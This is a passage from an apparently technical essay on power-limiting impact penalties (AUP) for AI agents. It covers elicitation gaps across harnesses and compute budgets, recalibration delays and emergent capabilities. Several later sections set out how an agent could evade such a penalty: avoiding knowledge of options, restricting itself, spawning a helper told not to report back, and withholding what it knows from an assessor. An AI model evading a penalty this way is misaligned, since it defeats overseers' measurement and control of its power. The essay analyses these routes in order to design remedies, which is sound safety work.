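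A designer who sets a penalty would prefer an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve, and treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question. Treating a test score as an upper bound assumes that nobody will get more out of the model in deployment than the tester did.

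A lucky result can also make the gap look larger than it is. If a tester tries 20 setups and keeps the best score, some of the improvement will be due to chance, so she should run the winning setup again. She should also check that the agent could have picked out the winning answer itself. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well agents organize scattered information, compared ways of combining three runs of GPT-5.6 Terra. Taking a consensus or a majority vote changed the average score by half a point or less. Using the reference answers to choose the best run for each task added 4.5 points, but a deployed agent doesn't have those answers.

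The elicitation gap concerns what a tester has managed to observe, whereas latent power consists of options missing from the agent's world model. If an agent knows how to do something but the test harness prevented it, there is an elicitation gap without latent power.

### Estimates from 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews *post-training enhancements*, which are techniques that improve a model after its initial training. It compares them by *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same performance without the enhancement.

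For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge and math. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much compute as the smaller model's, so the gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning took only about 0.1 per cent as much compute as the smaller model's original training. Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5. Some take much more compute to run. One method generated 100 solutions to each math problem and had a second model choose between them, which multiplied the compute needed to run it by 200.

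Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and warn that the original researchers may have chosen benchmarks that exaggerated the benefits. A large gain can also mean that extra training compute does little for a task. Training a model on human demonstrations and preferences gave an estimated gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but little or none on many other language tests. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to POWER, which averages over many goals.

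They found that many enhancements work only once a model is large enough, so a technique that failed on one model is worth retrying on the next. They also proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. METR (2024) suggested a similar margin for possible gains from later enhancements, including those made by someone who had stolen the model.

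### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

Results from September 2026 show how much a harness can matter to a recent model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results, published on the same day, for what was then OpenAI's newest model.

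The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between turns, the model keeps only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long conversation (*compaction*).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
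|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent, $26,098 | 98.6 per cent, $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent, $37,317 | 98.4 per cent, $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 per cent, $40,705 | 99.9 per cent, $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent, $48,090 | 98.4 per cent, $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 per cent, $38,166 | 98.0 per cent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 per cent, $49,791 | 96.7 per cent, $23,457 |

The best score is 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Adapter, so a tester who had used only the Standard harness would have missed at least 37.2 points. The better result also cost less, so the tester could have afforded it. Varying the reasoning effort would not have revealed the gap, because the Adapter's worst score is far above the Standard harness's best.

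OpenAI had already found the likely cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output tokens (the chunks of text a model writes). OpenAI reports only the combined effect, not how much each setting contributed. It has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

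ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, since it lets people compare models from different companies on equal terms. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. Of the 92.1 points between the headline figures, 54.9 came with the new model and 37.2 with the new harness.

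### A budget of $300 per problem

The second case involves spending more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. It had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

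Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same pre-release version of Astra, some with larger budgets or different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

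Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so these results show no elicitation gap if each attempt is limited to $300. If the limit is $650 and the agent can try more than once, the gap is at least three problems. Because the gap depends on the limit, a designer should measure it using the limit that will apply in deployment.

One of the three additional solutions came from the official run. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. When they recalculated the costs, they excluded this solution, a disproof of problem 1, because it had cost $405. They note that the correction is imperfect because the agent could see the wrong remaining budget and paced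 its work by it.

Astra made between two and five attempts at most of the other 63 problems, and all 172 attempts failed. This is good evidence that its average success rate on them was below 2 per cent in those setups. It is weaker evidence about any one problem, since three attempts at a problem with a one-in-three chance of success would all fail 30 per cent of the time. Finding all five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

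Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by October 29. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so the extra 12 can't be added to Astra's elicitation gap.

### Where extra compute helps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets, condensed long histories, and let models submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget rose from the upper end of what published tests usually allow.

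| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

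The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where a 625-fold increase made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. A question was counted as correct if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

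Larger budgets also let models finish longer tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80 per cent horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. A designer who always tests at the smaller budget would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving. AISI had earlier found that about 8 per cent of its tasks went unsolved until it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

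But more elaborate software doesn't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7 per cent of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 per cent with GPT-5. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its estimated horizon.

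In METR's comparison, the scoring code counted some correct answers as failures because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR scored those runs again. A tester who finds a large gap between two setups should read some of the failed runs before concluding that the model did better in one of them.

On *InfoOrgBench*, high reasoning effort used 12 per cent more tokens and lowered the average score by 1 point, which was within the margin of error. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This is a concern for designers of power penalties, because many ways of gaining access are easy to check. The office agent, for example, can tell at once whether a password worked or a job ran.

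### A higher score is not the same as more power

A benchmark score shows how well a model does at tasks and from starting points that somebody has chosen. Power also depends on what the agent has access to. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Raising an agent's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent does not by itself give it any new accounts or permissions. A time horizon measures how much human labor a model can replace, and models usually finish much faster than people do (METR, 2026), so a 14-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 14 hours.

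The benchmark score also doesn't determine the penalty. If a better harness makes the office agent twice as good at everything it already does, both auxiliary values double and the penalty stays at 0.1. If the harness instead helps the agent discover the cluster, the penalty rises to 2.0. Either change could accompany the same benchmark improvement, so the designer has to measure the auxiliary values again in the new setup. Asking the model for these values is a poor substitute because models often misjudge their own chances of success.

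### Did the new resource reveal an option or create one?

When a tester adds a tool and the agent can then do more, the earlier figure for the agent's power was too low if the agent could already have obtained or built the tool itself. Otherwise, the earlier figure was right at the time, and the new tool increased the agent's true power.

The following test separates the two. It follows from the definitions, and nobody appears to have tried it on a power penalty:

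1. Hold the weights, tasks, permissions and starting conditions fixed.
2. Add one resource at a time to the original setup. Then start from the full setup and remove one resource at a time, because some resources matter only in combination. A password and a browser may each be useless without the other.
3. Repeat each condition often enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Twenty runs per setup can't reliably separate a success rate of 8 per cent from one of 22 per cent, but 100 usually can.
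4. For each resource that makes a difference, ask whether the agent could have obtained it with its own permissions and within its working time. Where possible, find out by giving the agent a goal that requires the resource in an isolated copy of the environment.

| Resource | Could the agent have obtained it itself? | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Written step-by-step reasoning | Yes, if it can write before acting | An existing option |
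| A file of notes | Yes, if it can already save files | An existing option |
| A harness setting that retains hidden reasoning | No, if only the operator can change it | A new option |
| A larger token budget | Only if it can start more copies of itself or pay for more compute | Depends on its access |
| A cluster login from an administrator | Only if it can persuade the administrator | Partly an existing option |

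ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, which gave it a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote a maze solver, a combat planner and programs to predict how patrols would move. The testers created the option of running code when they supplied the sandbox, but Astra wrote the programs itself, so they showed what it could already do with a sandbox. Someone who deploys the same model with a command line should count such programs as part of its power from the first day.

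When an agent might have been able to get a resource by itself, the calculation needs a probability. Suppose the office agent's account is worth 11 without the cluster and 30 with it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that an administrator would give the agent a cluster login if it asked. The account's true value is already $0.7\times 11+0.3\times 30=16.7$. If an engineer then attaches the login without being asked, the value rises to 30. Of the total gain of 19, the agent already had 5.7 and the engineer created 13.3.

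The two kinds of gain call for different responses. If the agent could have obtained the resource itself, the designer should recalculate the penalties for its earlier choices, since those were too low as well. If an engineer created the option, AUP has no agent action to penalize, so the designer should compare the agent's auxiliary values with and without the tool in a test environment before anyone attaches the tool to the real system.

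### When to retest and what to report

How often to test on a schedule is a separate matter from the changes that should trigger a test at once. The evidence above supports retesting when any of these occurs:

- Engineers replace or fine-tune the model, or change its standing instructions.
- The agent gets a new tool, permission, password or connection, whether from a person or by its own efforts.
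- The harness starts to keep more of the agent's reasoning or history, or lets several agents share what they learn.
- The limit on tokens, time, attempts or parallel copies goes up, or the price falls so far that users can afford much more compute.
- The agent gains a way to check its work, such as a test suite or a message that says whether an answer was right.
- Somebody else gets a clearly better result from the same weights.

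If the model and the harness both change, the tester should run both models in both harnesses. Otherwise she can't tell how much of the difference came from each, which was the problem with comparing 99.9 and 7.8 per cent.

The report should give results at several budgets, since one number can't show whether the agent would do better with more. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score is still rising at the limit by

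$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score at a given number of tokens. The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they describe anything below 1 as weak growth. If an agent scores 40 per cent at 5 million tokens and 43 per cent at 10 million, $g$ is about 10, so the 43 per cent is only a lower bound. A low $g$ is no guarantee either, because it applies to one harness and another may do much better.

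Besides those results, a reader who has to set or judge the penalty needs to know:

- which version of the model the tester used, at what reasoning effort, and what the harness kept between turns;
- the tools and feedback available, and which of them the agent could have obtained itself;
- the limits on tokens, money, time and attempts, what each limit counted, and the actual cost;
- whether the score credits the first, last or best answer, and who or what chose the best one;
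- the number of runs, how much they varied, and which other setups the tester tried without success;
- the auxiliary values for acting and for waiting in each setup, with the penalty that follows from them.

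## Check whether the penalty rewards ignorance

An option can be missing from an agent's model because nobody has found it, or because whoever found it would be penalized. Suppose the designer penalizes the office agent when it learns that its account can run jobs. If the agent foresees the penalty, it may do better not to read the help page.

This kind of *strategic ignorance* requires some knowledge. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017), a review of research on people, counts someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would turn it down even if it were free. An agent that has never conceived of a cluster can deliberately avoid learning about it only if it suspects that the help page might contain something that would raise its penalty.

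### Why a standard agent never refuses free information

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximizes expected utility never does worse, on average, by looking at free information before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let $P(e)$ be the probability of observing $e$, and let $U(a,e)$ be the expected utility of action $a$ if $e$ is what the agent would observe. Then

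$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,U(a,e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a U(a,e).$$

On the left, the agent picks one action for every case. On the right, it looks first and picks the best action for each case. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state will do at least as well as one that has to use the same regime everywhere, because it could choose that regime for every state.

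The theorem applies only when looking involves nothing the agent counts as a cost, looking does not affect the events on which the success of its actions depends, and knowing the answer does not change what an action is worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would prefer the novel for its suspense, but a plot summary would spoil it, so she is better off choosing without reading one.

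### When the penalty depends on what the agent believes

A penalty on learning has the same effect as the plot summary, because it makes the agent's reward depend on what it knows as well as what it does. AUP does not penalize learning, but it calculates the penalty for an action from the agent's current beliefs. Whether this gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant depends on how the calculation treats uncertainty. The two cases below follow from the formula, with $\lambda=1$ and a task reward of 0.5 for opening the account. The agent can read the terms before deciding, without using a step.

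In one case, the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the account can run jobs on the cluster. If it doesn't read the terms, the penalty for opening the account is 0.29 and the net reward is 0.21. If it reads them, it will decline the account 10 per cent of the time and otherwise earn a net 0.4, for an average of 0.36. It should therefore read the terms, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

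In the other case, the account is equally likely to raise the agent's auxiliary value from 10 to 15 or to lower it to 5 by ending some existing access. The expected value is still 10, so an agent that hasn't read the terms faces no penalty and earns 0.5. If it reads them, it faces a penalty of 0.5 either way and earns nothing, so it does better to leave them unread.

AUP averages over the possibilities before taking the absolute value, so a possible gain can cancel a possible loss. A designer can fix this by calculating the penalty separately for each possibility and then averaging. In the second case, the penalty is then 0.5 whether or not the agent reads the terms, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. Each action now has a fixed net reward in each possible situation, as Good's proof requires.

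### People who choose not to know

Economists have studied a different reason to refuse free information. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person deciding whether to consume something that may harm her later. She can find out for free how harmful it is, but her preferences change over time and she can't bind her future self. She may therefore stop learning before she knows the answer. For example, a nonsmoker who overestimates the danger of smoking might avoid the real figures in case they tempt her to start. Carrillo and Mariotti show that all her successive selves are better off in outcomes with this kind of ignorance than with complete learning.

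The nonsmoker avoids information because of what she might do with it. Golman and colleagues distinguish this from avoiding information because the belief itself is unpleasant. In one experiment they describe, 16 per cent of participants gave up $10 rather than learn the result of a test for genital herpes. A penalty on learning is closer to this second motive because it applies even if the agent never uses what it has learned, though it needn't involve any feelings.

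### A console that might reveal an option

Suppose the office agent has access to an administration console that it has never inspected. It thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that inspecting the console would reveal an option worth 5 in task reward. The discovery would raise its modelled power from 10 to 30. If the designer charges for learning, the expected net reward for inspecting is

$$0.2\times 5 \;-\; 0.2\times\lambda\,\frac{30-10}{10} \;=\; 1-0.4\lambda.$$

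Above $\lambda=2.5$, the agent should leave the console alone. The table compares inspecting with not inspecting under this rule and the other charging rules introduced earlier.

| Rule | Net value of inspecting | At $\lambda=1$ | At $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP as it stands, if the agent can also inspect later | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AUP as it stands, if this is the only chance | $1-0.4\lambda$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
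| Charge on acquisition | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge on learning | $1-0.4\lambda$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Charge on learning, waived if the agent gives up the option | $0.2\max(5-2\lambda,\,0)$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Charge in full at both times | $1-0.4\lambda$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Charge on use | $0.2\max(5-2\lambda,\,0)$ | 0.6 | 0 |

If the penalty applies to acquisition, the agent was already penalized when it got access to the console, so inspecting it now adds no penalty. Under AUP, the penalty depends on whether the agent could also inspect the console later. If it can inspect only now, inspecting counts as a gain in power because it raises the expected auxiliary value to $0.2\times30+0.8\times10=14$, compared with 10 for waiting.

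At $\lambda=4$, a penalty on use makes inspecting the console worth zero to the agent, since it wouldn't use what it found. A penalty on learning makes the value negative, so the agent would give up as much as 0.6 of task reward to avoid inspecting it.

The threshold depends on how useful the option is for the task, not on the chance of discovery, which multiplies both the gain and the penalty. The agent would avoid the console above $\lambda=0.5$ if the option were worth only 1, and at any positive $\lambda$ if it were worth nothing. A power penalty is meant to measure what the agent could do besides its task, but it gives the agent the most reason not to discover powerful options that are no use for filing.

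The calculation so far assumes the designer's starting figure of 10 ignores the agent's suspicion. If the figure includes it, the agent's power before inspecting is 14, and inspection will either raise it to 30 or lower it to 10. If the penalty counts gains as positive and losses as negative, its expected value is zero, so the agent should inspect at any $\lambda$. If the penalty counts changes in both directions as positive, the result is slightly worse than before, and the threshold falls to about 2.2.

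The earlier proposal to apply an estimated penalty on acquisition and correct it later needs similar care. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of $0.4\lambda$ when it gains access to the console and another $1.6\lambda$ if it finds the option, but the designer cancels the initial $0.4\lambda$ if the agent hasn't found the option by the end. The agent can then guarantee the cancellation by never looking. If the designer cancels the penalty only after a completed inspection finds no option, the expected correction from inspecting is zero and inspecting is worth 1 again. This works only if the designer's estimate of 20 per cent is close to the agent's.

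### Avoidance without a plan to avoid

An agent that does the console calculation and stays away is deliberately avoiding knowledge, but training can produce the same behavior in an agent that suspects nothing. At $\lambda=4$, an agent that inspects the console in 100 training episodes will earn nothing extra in about 80 of them and lose 3 in each of the other 20. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to make inspections rarer, even if the agent can't predict the penalty.

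Training can also favor an incomplete world model. Suppose two versions of the office agent are identical except that only one represents the cluster. The version that omits it opens the account and scores 0.4 by its own figures, while the other declines and scores zero. A designer who picks the higher score will keep the version that underestimates its power. Value-equivalent models can omit the cluster because it makes no difference to filing, but here the omission also raises the score. This bias is strongest if training adjusts the world model to increase the penalized reward. A designer can reduce it by training the model only to predict what happens, and by comparing versions with a penalty calculated outside both of them.

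Developers may also look less hard if a discovery means a stricter penalty, a less useful product or a delayed release. Golman and colleagues describe a program to reduce pollution in Chesapeake Bay that relied on a computer model of the water. The model showed steady improvement while water samples showed no discernible change, and the field measurements that could have confirmed the failure got little attention or money. They also point out that the law can encourage ignorance by making people liable only for dangers they knew about or should have known about.

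Knowing how a choice affects someone else can create an obligation even when nobody is watching. In another experiment they review, people chose how to divide money and could find out, privately and for free, how their choice would affect the other person. Only 56 per cent chose to find out. Participants chose the selfish division more often than in a version that showed everyone the consequences.

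Avoidance is harder to recognize in a company, because testing is expensive and a developer who skips it may only be saving money. One way to tell is to offer the test for free. If an outside team would do the work and the test would put nothing else at risk, a developer who still refuses probably doesn't want the result.

### Armstrong's self-restriction objection

Ignorance resembles a more general way to evade AUP that Stuart Armstrong describes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. AUP measures what an agent could do if it pursued other goals, so the agent can lower the measurement by restricting its own future actions, including ones it never intended to take.

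In Armstrong's grid world, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the auxiliary reward is for reaching a red one. The short route to the blue button passes near the red one. Taking that route would make the red button easier to reach, so a robot that avoids the penalty has to take a longer one. But if the robot can first make itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the short route without the penalty. The restriction doesn't reduce the robot's own reward, which doesn't depend on the red button.

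The robot can also build a second robot, programmed to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During construction, the first robot's ability to reach the red button stays the same. Afterwards the first robot does nothing, so AUP compares inaction with inaction and gives a penalty of zero, whatever the second robot does.

Turner basically agreed with the objection and wondered whether a different design would remove the incentive. His other improvements to AUP had not fixed the problem, which he took as evidence that it was harder than earlier ones. But critics had declared AUP doomed before over problems that proved fixable, and he would have been surprised if this one were fatal.

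Armstrong (2020) argues in a later post, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, that the cause is the search for the best policy among those open to the agent, not the way AUP resets its baseline at every step. An agent can change the result of that search by changing which policies are open to it. POWER and empowerment also take a maximum over what the agent could do, so the same trick would work against a penalty based on either.

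Ignorance also shrinks the set of policies, but only in the agent's model. It is a cruder tool for the agent, because the robot can choose exactly which movements to give up, whereas an agent that leaves the console alone doesn't know what it is missing and can't use it for its task. Ignorance is in one respect worse for the designer, because a robot that can't turn has lost the ability to reach the red button quickly, while an agent that hasn't inspected the console still has whatever options it offers, and a colleague's message could reveal them tomorrow.

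An agent could combine the two. It might start another program, tell it to use the console however it likes, and ask it not to report back. The first agent's modelled power would stay low while the second program used the option. Armstrong points out that for this to work, a robot has to give up some control over its helper, since helpers that obey it count toward its own power. Similarly, the office agent would have to give up some knowledge of what its helper could do.

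Armstrong's result also suggests a link to the economics. He shows that an impact penalty can make an agent's present and future preferences conflict, and the person in Carrillo and Mariotti's model stops learning because of such a conflict. But the two conflicts have different causes, and nobody has shown that Carrillo and Mariotti's theorem applies to AUP.

### Remedies

If the penalty applies when the agent acquires access to the console, the agent has no reason to avoid the console afterwards. But an outside assessor has to set the penalty, and its size can reveal what the account does. If most accounts carry a penalty of 0.1 and this one carries 2.0, an agent that sees the figures can infer that the account does more than store files. The designer could hide this by applying the same average penalty to every account of a given type, but that penalty would be too small for the dangerous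 ones.

An outside assessor also gives the agent a new incentive to withhold what it knows. If the agent knows about the cluster and the assessor doesn't, the penalty is smaller. The assessor should therefore not rely only on the agent's own reports.

Another remedy is to penalize the agent only when it uses an option, not when it discovers one. The agent then never gains by staying ignorant, and the designer is more likely to see what it finds. For options that do their damage on first use, it is better to penalize learning and waive the penalty if the agent gives up the option. This requires that the agent can really give it up. Deleting a password from its notes isn't enough if it can look the password up again.

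The designer can also have a second agent explore a copy of the office, with no penalty on its discoveries, and add what it finds to the penalty calculation. The working agent's penalty then no longer depends on whether it inspects the console itself. A comment under *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* supports this separation, suggesting that evading an impact penalty depends on whether the agent or something external calculates it.

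The explorer also has to be trained separately from the working agent. If they share weights that learn from the penalized reward, each discovery can make the explorer less likely to search. Rewarding the explorer for finding new effects would counter this, but it might then report trivial differences as discoveries. The explorer's managers also need some separation from the release schedule, because managers responsible for meeting the release date may give even a good explorer little time to run.

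For serious options, the best combination is probably a separate explorer with a penalty on acquisition, because the working agent then doesn't have to report anything that would raise its own penalty. The designer should still replace the explorer whenever the working agent improves.

### Has anyone observed the effect?

No published experiment appears to have shown a power penalty making an AI agent avoid learning about its options. The AUP experiments described earlier could hardly have done so, because the planning agents had complete models of their grids, and in SafeLife the auxiliary network stopped learning before the main agent began. The experiments on people show that strategic ignorance exists, but not how often a trained agent would choose it.

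Researchers could use the console for a simple test by telling an agent the odds and the charging rule, varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 4, and recording how often it inspects. They should also let it give up reward to keep the console closed. Under a charge on learning, an agent that maximizes its penalized reward should stop inspecting when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5 and, at $\lambda=4$, give up as much as 0.6 in reward to keep the console closed. Under a charge on use, it should also have no reason to inspect above 2.5, but it shouldn't give up any reward to keep the console closed.

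The researchers could distinguish deliberate avoidance from a trained habit by testing some agents before any training with the penalty and others afterwards, then telling the agents that the penalty no longer applies. An agent that was deliberately avoiding the console should start to inspect it, while one with a trained habit may keep avoiding it.

The runs with $\lambda=0$ matter because an agent can refuse free information for reasons unrelated to a penalty. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a hand that an observer can place only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the observer can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the number is probably even. Someone who expected to bet on that basis would do better not to look.

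## Shorten the delay between a capability gain and a corrected penalty

An agent with no reason to stay ignorant can still work under an outdated penalty. The *recalibration interval* is the time between a gain in capability and the penalty update that accounts for it.

Suppose a company runs office agents for many customers and recomputes their auxiliary values only after a test. Until now, accounts have only stored files, so the values of 11 for opening one and 10 for waiting are correct. Then a software update lets accounts run jobs on a cluster. The true value of opening an account rises to 30, but the penalty stays at 0.1 instead of rising to 2.0.

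### The parts of the interval

The table divides the interval into stages, with made-up but plausible lengths. The update arrives halfway between two tests.

| Stage | Tests every six months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| The update arrives, and the next test begins | 90 days | 15 days |
| The test detects the gain | 14 days | 14 days |
| The company recomputes the penalty | 10 days | 10 days |
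| The new penalty changes the agents' behavior | 6 days | 6 days |
| Total | 120 days | 45 days |

More frequent tests shorten only the first stage, so even with daily tests the interval would be about 30 days. The length of the last stage depends on the type of agent. An agent that plans with the penalty can use the new figures immediately, while one that learned its habits under the old penalty may need more training before it starts declining accounts.

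If customers offer ten accounts a day in total, the agents will wrongly open 1,200 accounts in the 120 days before a correction with six-monthly tests, or 450 in the 45 days with monthly tests. With $r$ offers a day and an interval of $T$ days, the agents open $rT$ accounts and hold them for a total of $rT^2/2$ account-days before the correction. That is 72,000 account-days over 120 days and about 10,000 over 45, so the shorter interval reduces the total time at risk by a much larger factor than the number of accounts. Even after the correction, AUP won't make the agents give up accounts they already have, so the company has to review those separately.

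The size of the gain matters too. If the update had raised an account's value only to 14, the delay would have caused no wrong decisions, because the agents should still open accounts worth less than 15. Above 15, every offer during the delay leads to a wrong decision, and a larger gain makes each one worse without adding more. At 16, the penalty omits 5 units of auxiliary value per account, and at 30 it omits 19.

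### How much can change between tests

If a quantity doubles every $D$ days, it grows by a factor of $2^{T/D}$ in $T$ days. Time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, provide two example doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put it at about four months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

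| Time between tests | Growth between tests, doubling every 4 months | Growth between tests, doubling every 89 days | Growth by the time of correction, 30 days after the test begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 4.1-fold | 3.4-fold or 5.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold or 2.6-fold |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold or 1.6-fold |

These are growth rates for task length, which isn't a measure of power. The rates for the newest models are also uncertain, because METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The table shows roughly how quickly a test can go out of date if power grows steadily at a similar rate.

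### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

The calculation is less useful if gains come in jumps. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an early example in *Grokking*. They trained neural networks on small datasets generated by algorithms, and some networks overfitted, learning the training examples without learning to handle new ones. With much more training, their performance on new examples rose from chance to perfect. A tester who watched only the training results would have had no warning, because those were already good.

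*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced this delay to a mismatch in how training and test errors depend on the size of the network's weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in the algorithmic tasks where it was first seen. The delay therefore depends on how the network is trained, though neither paper establishes how often it happens in large language models.

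Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, compared models of different sizes and called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their description of the pattern, in which models perform at random up to a certain scale and then do much better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their caveat that many abilities instead improve smoothly, some get worse with scale, and others never rise above chance in any model.

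Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that accuracy and exact match can jump while the probability a model assigns to each correct token rises smoothly.

Their reply is only partly reassuring for a power penalty. Suppose the office agent must get all ten steps right to run a cluster job. Its account is worth 30 if it succeeds and 11 if it fails.

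| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Correct penalty for opening the account |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 0.11 |
| 70 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.15 |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.30 |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.76 |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 1.24 |

The agent's skill at each step can improve smoothly, but its power rises sharply near the end because a ten-step job is useless unless every step is correct. The right decision changes when the chance of success at each step reaches about 86 per cent. A tester who records only completed jobs will see almost nothing until late. Recording progress on each step therefore gives better warning, but the completion rate is closer to what the penalty has to measure.

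Smoother metrics did not remove every jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that they made the improvement continuous for some of the original abilities. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that some discontinuities remain, including cases where training runs with different random seeds fall into two distinct groups. If each run either acquires an ability or doesn't, the average over many runs could rise gradually while each model changes suddenly. In that case, testers should test the model that people will use rather than one from another training run.

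The most recent evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a late-2026 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It reports that the average log-loss of OpenAI's models on text they had not seen in training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for models with striking new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels.

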